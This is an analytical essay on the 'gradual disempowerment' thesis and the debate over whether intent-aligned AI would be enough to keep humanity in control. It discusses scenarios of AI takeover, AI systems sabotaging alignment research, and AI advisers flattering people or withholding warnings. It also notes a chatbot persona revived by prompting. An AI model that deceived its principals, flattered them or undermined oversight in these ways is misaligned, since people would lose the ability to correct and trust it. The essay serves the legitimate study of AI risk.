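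Companies would have reason to switch from human workers to AI because their rivals will, because they can copy an AI system but not an experienced employee, and because human workers come with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes. Expectations speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon translate better than people won't train as a translator, so publishers find fewer translators to hire and have more reason to buy the AI.

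Wages may give no early warning. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI takes over the last tasks.

People could also grow richer while losing influence. Suppose they buy 70 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output then grows a hundredfold, to 10,000, while their spending grows fivefold, to 350, they are five times richer but their share of demand has fallen from 70 per cent to 3.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people who are five times richer can afford only half as much land and energy as before.

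Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but automated forces might do neither.

The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive a new source of income, although Norway still needs its citizens to work and defend it.

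David Duvenaud, a co-author who used to lead a team at Anthropic, developed this part of the argument in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He thinks competition between countries spread democracy, because educating people and giving them a political voice made a country richer and stronger in war. Once AI does the work and the fighting, the same competition could favour countries that restrict their citizens. He imagines 30 or 40 per cent of people with no job and plenty of time to protest. A government that tolerated all their protests might collapse, so it would crack down. Voters might keep electing politicians who promise to protect human jobs, but competition would leave those politicians no workable way to do so.

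Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and customs that spread from person to person and compete. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out with them. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems can create, choose and pass on ideas, a belief could keep spreading even if it is ruinous for people.

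The paper's early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so the character entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B adopts it after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that AI systems can carry a cultural pattern, though Sydney did little harm.

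### How the three affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between companies, governments and culture can do harm, even though they might also let governments restrain companies, voters restrain governments and a healthy culture restrain everybody. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

A sensible fix to one institution can also put more strain on another, and leave citizens relying on institutions that need them less. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Citizens now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. To keep it in check, they demand more frequent votes. But AI now produces most of what voters read and watch, so voting protects them only as far as that content is honest. The government could regulate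 the media, but that would give it control over what its critics can publish.

This explains how a problem would spread once it had started. Institutions that still serve people could equally well help one another continue to do that, so the argument also needs a reason why at least one would stop. The paper's main reason is that people stop earning wages.

### Loyal AI and principals without power

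Kulveit and colleagues write that "methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient" to stop this process. They argue that institutions could drift away from human interests even if each AI system did its job successfully.

Christiano had answered the Production Web, Critch's story about automated companies, by saying that loyal companies would hand their profits to their shareholders. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of what would protect the shareholders. Suppose Alder's AI is entirely loyal, earns a fortune and tries to pay it all to Alder's owners. The government taxes most of it away to build data centres, because it is competing with other governments that do the same. The AI argues the owners' case as well as anyone could, but the government no longer needs the owners for anything, so they still lose the money.

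Much of the 2021 debate was about whether loyal AI systems could bargain well enough to prevent a disaster. In this scenario, they could bargain very well and still fail, because the people they represent have nothing left to offer and no authority to enforce a deal. This is therefore an objection to the fourth step of the sufficiency claim, where principals authorise an agreement and somebody enforces it. The scenario depends on ordinary competition, which gives companies and countries more reason to hand so much over to AI, but it doesn't require a war or a race in which one reckless company ruins everyone.

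The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the "Phase 2" problem. Phase 1 is solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse, and Phase 2 is keeping people in control afterwards. He stresses that people could lose control even if AI systems are aligned and never disobey, revolt or collude. The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude against people. Mowshowitz replied, correctly, that the gradual disempowerment paper never assumes they would.

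Mowshowitz adds the assumption that many AI systems will soon have no owner directing them. He argues that someone who wants to make money will do best by giving an AI that goal and leaving it alone, and that people who insist on approving each decision will lose to those who don't. This is plausible, but an AI that runs a business without supervision can still send its owner the profits, so losing day-to-day control doesn't by itself explain why people would lose the money.

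### Whether loyal AI would raise the alarm

The most detailed criticism of the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. The critic thinks the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. The critic also asks how the process could disempower the people at the top, such as the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies. Like Shulman in 2021, the critic expects loyal and truthful AI to warn these people in time, and expects such a small group to be able to cooperate.

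If these people still lost control, the most likely explanation would be that their AI had misled them or failed to represent them. The critic guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In the discussion under the critique, Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. He expects the AI systems of governments and large companies to serve those institutions, and he thinks the person nominally in charge of an institution is often closer to its servant than its master. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money. Today the office collects money in the King's name,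 but he has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

If a government's AI serves the state in this way, officials may approve decisions that none of them shaped. If it serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist. The critic asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

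Another reader pointed out that kings didn't lose their powers peacefully. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly to avoid the same fate. On this view, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual drift.

Kulveit's reply identifies a gap in the sufficiency claim. A principal can be an institution, so every AI could be perfectly aligned with its principal even if no living person controlled any principal. The claim's condition would then be met, but people could still be powerless. The critic is right that officials could prevent this by keeping control of their AI's goals, but that takes foresight from the officials as well as loyalty from the AI.

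Another co-author gave a reason why even well-advised leaders might give up control. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then takes over. Accepting brings power in the short run, which pushes others to accept too. The critic thought this must involve misalignment, because the leader could hand over to an AI that shared his interests. The co-author replied that some people might deliberately build AI that seeks power, and added that the deeper worry was how much performance is lost in making AI safe. If safer systems perform much worse, competition will keep people from using them even when engineers know how to build them.

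Like the Production Web, this argument about cost casts doubt on whether loyal AI will spread, not on whether it would be enough.

The argument's force depends on whether keeping AI loyal sets its owner back once or repeatedly, as another participant in the debate about the paper noted. Suppose Alder keeps its AI loyal, Birch doesn't, and they start with equal resources. If loyalty sets Alder back 10 per cent once, Alder ends up with 47 per cent of their combined resources. If it sets Alder back 10 per cent with every new generation of AI, Alder has 26 per cent after ten generations and about half of 1 per cent after fifty.

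The critic also doubted that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. If AI systems are aligned enough to do honest alignment research, millions of copies working more than 100 times faster than people should soon make them better aligned. If they are misaligned enough to sabotage the research, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. The argument is strong if somebody assigns the systems to that work, but a society that is content with its AI may not do so.

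The critic then tried to construct the strongest version of the story in which developers have solved alignment. Companies might choose not to sell truthful AI, because customers and governments prefer to hear that they are doing well and because warnings about losing control make the companies look bad. People would then get the flattering advice they asked for and never hear the warnings. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still not a large threat, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and companies could use truthful models internally.

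A co-author asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers if good advice is so valuable. The critic conceded that AI advisers might fail to warn people about a future much worse than it could have been, though they would be more likely to warn about one in which everybody dies.

### Whether the owners would keep control

The critic also thinks that owners of capital would stay in charge even if everyone else lost influence. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, competition from cheap copies should push their pay down to roughly what they cost to run, leaving them nothing to save. Governments can tax anything they earn above that, and loyal AI can invest on the owners' behalf. This would mean great inequality, but humanity would still control the economy.

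Income from capital is less secure than it looks. One defender of the paper pointed out that a worker whose savings disappear can earn more money, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. If AI does all the jobs, everybody will be in the pensioner's position, and a single change in the law could ruin them.

The critic suggests that the state could give each person a lump sum, require them to invest it and let them spend only the return. At a return of 3 per cent, a grant of $1 million would provide $30,000 a year. People would no longer depend on the government to pay them every year, although a later government could still repeal the law or tax the fund.

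The defender also noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers. Another reader replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and that they favor rich investors over poor ones but don't obviously help machines gain wealth at people's expense.

Wiblin put the ownership argument to Duvenaud, who compared future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Much of that wealth went to other people, however, which weakens the analogy. The comparison shows that today's owners may lose their position, but one would also expect that if power became concentrated in a new group of people.

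Duvenaud expects the real danger to come after a long, comfortable period in which goods and services become very cheap and people live in luxury while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually, he thinks, something basic, such as land or power, becomes scarce. A government may then see a family living on one acre as selfish, because the same resources could run millions of simulated beings it considers more deserving. Duvenaud admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small income forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument.

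Even if the critic is right about ownership, the strong form of the sufficiency claim fails. A world where a few hundred people own everything can be Pareto-efficient, but few people would call it a good collective outcome. The critic considers extreme concentration of power a more serious danger than the one the paper describes.

A later paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), scores human influence from 0, where people have no meaningful say, to 1, where their influence is strong. A permanent loss of influence requires both a low score and no realistic way for people to regain it. The paper doesn't specify how influence must be divided among people, so the few hundred owners' control might count as strong human influence or as almost none, depending on whose interests the assessor thinks should count.

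### What anyone could measure, and when to act

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, how much popular media people still create, and how complex laws have become, which is a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand the rules they live under. These measures don't distinguish useful help from lost control. For example, a company might serve its customers better by letting AI make nearly all its decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

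Other follow-up work describes parts of the mechanism. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which companies adopt capable AI, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes an earlier stage. Before workers compete with independent AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it.

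The account also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped while institutions still needed people for some essential work, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

Few estimates of the overall risk exist, and they are personal judgements. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100, from any cause, at 70 to 80 per cent. He thinks the most likely future is that gradual disempowerment partly happens, and then alignment fails or a faster takeover occurs. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand the Earth over to AI in a way that leads to human extinction.

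The critic would leave most of the work until later, because a slow process gives people time to study it and to use powerful AI against it. Mowshowitz would rather ask an already aligned AI to solve this problem than ask an unreliable one to solve alignment, but he warns that some steps, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone, may be irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues expect loyal AI to help. They suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully, along with taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps without international agreement, because countries that held back might fall behind countries whose citizens had even less influence. They also worry that as people lose influence, the usual ways of regaining it could weaken. While Alder employs 10,000 people, a strike could win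 them seats on its board. Once Alder employs ten, a loyal AI could still draft their demands, but the company would have little reason to consider them.

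## Whether anyone claimed that intent alignment is enough

A loyal AI drafting demands that companies can ignore is a hard case for the strong form of the sufficiency claim, but it refutes an actual view only if somebody holds that form. The strong form is that intent alignment is enough for good collective outcomes, with no further condition. An example is "If every company's AI is loyal to that company, humanity will be fine." "Loyal advisers would remove most of the danger from AI" is the middle form, and "Loyal advisers would stop the race between Alder and Birch" is too narrow because it covers only one story.

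The speaker also has to mean intent alignment, but people have used the word "aligned" far more broadly. Under an early MIRI definition, a smarter-than-human system is aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In another discussion, a participant objected to calling an AGI aligned whenever running it leads to good long-term results, because alignment research would then include nearly everything relevant to existential risk, even the physics of possible high-energy accidents. Someone who uses the word that way and says alignment is enough is only repeating the definition.

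### The statements that come closest

The table grades the main candidates. All are comments on the two posts that Critch published in November 2020 and March 2021.

| Speaker and year | Words | Strength | Hedge or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2020 | "many important problems in the world even if we can align AI" | Denies the strong form | None |
| Kosoy, 2021 | "plausible we can reduce cooperation to 'just' solving single-single alignment" | Near the strong form, for cooperation only | "Plausible"; she wants more research |
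| Shulman, 2021 | "seem to eliminate a supermajority of the risk" | Middle form | Leaders with aligned advisers might still knowingly take huge risks |
| A commenter, 2021 | "a pretty good place for delegating single-multi, and multi-multi to the AIs" | Near the strong form, as a plan | "It seems like"; follows a question to Critch |
| Christiano, 2021 | "too weak to do anything before the end of time" | Strong, about one mechanism | Unless single/single alignment is hard |
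| Another commenter, 2021 | "we also shouldn't end up in worlds where we have 'little human insight'" | Strong, about the Production Web | Requires "really satisfying" solutions to alignment |
| Shah, 2021 | "the story would no longer seem very plausible" | Strong, about two stories | He thinks better coordination would have the same effect |

None of these is the strong form. Kosoy comes close, but she was writing about whether aligned systems could learn to cooperate, which is a separate question from whom they serve. In one of the futures she had described in 2020, a small minority with loyal AI gains absolute power, and that minority's systems might cooperate perfectly with one another.

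The commenter who wrote of a "pretty good place" was summarizing the alignment-first plan in a sentence. Reaching a good place to delegate from is only the start of that plan, which can still fail if the principals refuse the deal or the race ends first.

Christiano's remark about the end of time applies only to Critch's argument that growth-seekers would slowly crowd out everyone else, though it sounds the most absolute. He still counted war among the obvious ways competition could do harm.

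His longer summary of the disagreement also suggests that he didn't think alignment was enough. He thought the stories in Critch's 2021 post "would basically be resolved" if single/single alignment worked well, but he also compared other ways of helping society deal with its problems. He ranked better cooperation above giving people bigger brains and below making people's and institutions' beliefs more accurate, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought alignment was enough.

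In the last two rows of the table, both Shah and the commenter who wanted "really satisfying" solutions thought that coordination could work instead. In their view, people would be fine if they could agree on an acceptable level of existential risk, build nothing that exceeded it, and give themselves time to work out alignment. This supports working on agreements as much as it supports working on alignment.

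Everyone in the table was answering a critic in public, where people tend to choose their words carefully. Their comments show what they would defend, but they may have assumed more.

### Who said that others believed it

In his November 2020 post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch wrote that a number of blogs seemed to treat "AI existential safety", "AI alignment" and "AI safety" as near-synonyms. He named LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of this debate took place, and called the habit a mistake, at least for guiding technical work. Critch had been a research fellow at MIRI, so he knew the people he was describing. But he cited only the two websites and no particular statement, and people can use words loosely without believing what their usage implies. Christiano, the obvious person to defend the habit, strongly agreed that separate terms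 were useful.

Wei Dai made a subtler complaint, that Christiano's definition implied a ranking of problems. He also expected the term "alignment" to cause confusion in practice. MIRI had earlier used "Friendliness" for a goal that included understanding people's values better, and in his view had then replaced the word with "alignment" as an exact synonym. Someone who heard that alignment was the most urgent problem might therefore take the claim to be much wider or much narrower than the speaker meant.

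Christiano's first reply was mostly about terminology, but he later accepted part of the complaint. He wrote that it was bad to use a definition to imply that some research deserves more or less priority, and he regretted the sentence in his 2018 post that called the excluded problems much less urgent. He didn't think it obvious that alignment mattered more than those problems, and he wanted the categories separate so that people could compare them. This is strong evidence against reading the strong form into his definition. It also shows that Dai had found a real implication in the text, since Christiano withdrew it.

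Sammy Martin, later a co-author of the 2022 posts on conflict between AGIs, made a similar charge in the discussion of Critch's 2020 post. He suggested that experiments with learning agents might reveal a harmful way future AI systems would coordinate, which a new regulation could then prevent. He wrote that one could always say single/single alignment would prevent this, but asked why you would "put all your hopes on plan A". Christiano answered that he wasn't taking a strong stand in favour of doing so, but was trying to understand why Critch considered plan B much more important, even before allowing for how few people worked on it.

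In 2021, Critch thought humanity was on track to fail at bargaining unless technical work on bargaining made major progress, and he guessed that Christiano thought humanity was on track to succeed. Christiano replied that the competition Critch feared was too weak to matter much, so the bargain was less necessary than Critch believed. But Christiano also raised the danger of war between blocs that save at different rates, and Critch replied that he hadn't realised other people were thinking about it.

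Critics from cooperation research, such as Dafoe and colleagues, didn't name anyone they were arguing against. Another critic, who thinks loyal AI would give its operators dangerous amounts of power, checked what Christiano had said and reported that he accepted alignment wasn't sufficient. The critic read him as calling it necessary because he had said it "might be the minimum you'd want out of your AI".

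More recent attributions of the claim are no firmer. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd asked readers to convince him that the answer was no, and none of their suggestions looked workable to him. Their reasons for hope depended on public alarm or on a small number of holders of intent-aligned AI, so they weren't making the strong claim that intent alignment is enough by itself.

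Another commenter cited *AI 2027* to argue that if alignment is solvable, coordination is at least as easy. The commenter said *AI 2027* presents it as easy for American and Chinese systems to design the treaty-enforcing AI Consensus-1 together. This misreads the scenario, since the Chinese system is misaligned even in the hopeful ending. A forecast that includes a treaty also doesn't show that treaties are easy.

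Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, describes people who may come closer to the strong form without knowing it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he asks why experts disagree so sharply about the danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI). He argues that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find it implausible that an ASI would go rogue, meaning escape human control. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that ASI would confer, and how much easier it would make it to create dangerous technologies.

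The people he criticises argue that no AI will go rogue, so there is no existential risk. That conclusion needs the extra premise that AI under human control can't cause an existential catastrophe, which is very nearly the strong form applied to extinction. On this account, sceptics about AI risk, rather than alignment researchers, are the most likely to hold the strong form. But the sceptics may never have considered the premise, so it's more accurate to say that their argument depends on it than that they believe it.

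### What AI companies have said

In their statements, the leading companies mostly deny the strong form of the claim. When OpenAI announced its "superalignment" team in July 2023, it wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would require new governance institutions as well as a solution to alignment.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), with Rohin Shah as first author, is more explicit. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one system's alignment wouldn't have prevented the harm. Critch had already borrowed the term from Dafoe for what worried him most. The paper concentrates on technical answers to misuse and misalignment, but its classification shows that Shah and his co-authors didn't think those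 two problems were the whole danger.

Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) comes nearer to the alignment-first plan. He suggested that the best path might be to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He meant more by alignment than Christiano does, since he wanted systems that act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Achieving that would already solve much of the collective problem, because the systems would serve everyone's long-term wishes and not just those of each operator. Even so, Altman added the second step of making superintelligence widely available, which Herd fears because it puts powerful systems in the hands of many rivals.

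Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) treats AI as dangerous even if it is loyal. He imagines a country of geniuses in a data centre and first asks what the geniuses themselves might want. He then supposes that they do as they are told, and considers the people who would use them to cause destruction or seize power, and the economic disruption they would cause even if everybody used them peacefully. His call in September 2026 for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of AI is consistent with this view.

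A company gives up very little by listing risks, and it may say that governance is necessary while leaving it to governments. These statements are therefore good evidence of what the companies' leaders believe but weak evidence of what the companies will do. They are fairly clear evidence that the leaders don't hold the strong form of the claim, because a company that wanted to reassure the public would have good reason to say that alignment was enough.

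### When a view about priorities sounds like a view about sufficiency

Much of the confusion comes from arguments about what the next researcher should do. Someone can believe that alignment is the best thing to work on and still deny that it is enough. Suppose that misaligned AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that rivalry between people with intent-aligned AI carries a separate 10 per cent. A year of one researcher's time lowers the first risk by 0.002 percentage points or the second by 0.001. Each researcher should then choose alignment for as long as these rates last. But even if they eliminated the first risk, half of the original danger would remain.

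The reverse is also possible, so neither belief can be inferred from the other. Somebody might believe that loyal AI would be entirely sufficient, but think that researchers had only a 5 per cent chance of building it in time, and so work on a treaty to delay more powerful systems.

Critch and the alignment researchers misheard one another in this way. Critch complained that whenever he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing for an additional person to work on, people thought he meant nobody should work on it, and they replied that it was the most valuable thing. Christiano thought the misunderstanding was partly Critch's fault, because Critch had written that an additional deep-thinking researcher shouldn't go into making alignment cheaper or easier. Christiano found that pretty similar to telling people not to work on alignment. He also said he wasn't really claiming that alignment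 was the most important thing to work on, only that it was among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI in particular.

Shah explained his own replies differently. He had never thought that Critch wanted him to change jobs. He thought Critch was telling a large audience something false about an important subject, so he corrected it. By then, though, Critch had convinced him that the question of which field was better for an additional researcher didn't matter very much.

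Once Critch and Christiano put the ranking aside, they disagreed little about sufficiency. Critch wrote that solving the problem meant being good at both cooperation and alignment, and that he would no more say "cooperation is all you need" than "alignment is all you need". Christiano replied that they seemed to be on broadly the same page. He would have said that people are more likely to end up with aligned systems if they understand alignment better, get better at coordinating to deploy aligned systems ahead of others, or become wiser.

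### Whether people assumed it without saying so

People seem to have relied on the claim for years without writing it down. The best evidence is how many readers found Critch's point new. One reviewer of his 2021 post found some of its assumptions unconvincing but still made every person he mentored study it. He thought people with the forum's usual way of thinking could very easily miss its point that a catastrophe doesn't require any single agent to take over the world. Another reader openly stated the middle form of the claim, answering that most of the problem is about agents with goals of their own and that the post distracted people from it.

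Some discussion also assumes that people will delegate cooperation to AI. In a forum thread asking which opinions about many people delegating to many AI systems deserved scrutiny, one contributor remarked that AI systems would presumably do "most" of the work on cooperation, but thought it worth starting now because the benefits might then arrive much earlier. A reply pointed out that if people ask a fairly well-aligned AI to solve such a problem, it may return an answer they can't understand, and that they will be better able to judge the answer if they have studied the problem themselves.

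Treating all AI risk as a transition risk may also have encouraged the assumption that intent alignment is enough. Nick Bostrom distinguishes the risks of a transition, which end once it is over, from the risks of a state, which last as long as the state does. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because it goes away once developers know how to build aligned systems. Ambitious people's use of loyal AI is a state risk. If misalignment carried a one-off risk of 20 per cent and misuse of loyal AI a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the cumulative risk from misuse would overtake the risk from misalignment after about four decades and reach 39 per cent over a century. Someone who considers only the transition will tend to stop the analysis at the point where alignment succeeds.

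Other evidence counts against the idea that people tacitly made the strong claim. One reader objected that Critch was being unfair to AI safety researchers, because many of them did think about processes that no single agent controls, but under other names. Critch agreed that he should have asked for more communication between these researchers and researchers elsewhere. His post already had a section on cases where people concerned about existential risk had thought well about such processes.

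Critch also said that nearly everybody concerned with existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation. He gave no count, and even an exact count wouldn't show how many of them assumed that alignment is enough. People who merely think alignment is where they can help most would take the same jobs and write the same papers.

How people act when they stop to consider the question is more informative. Herd had been helping developers solve alignment, and he expected them to succeed. But he wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted to keep helping until he had a clearer idea of the likely consequences. He had never claimed that alignment was enough, but he had worked on it without first settling whether it was.
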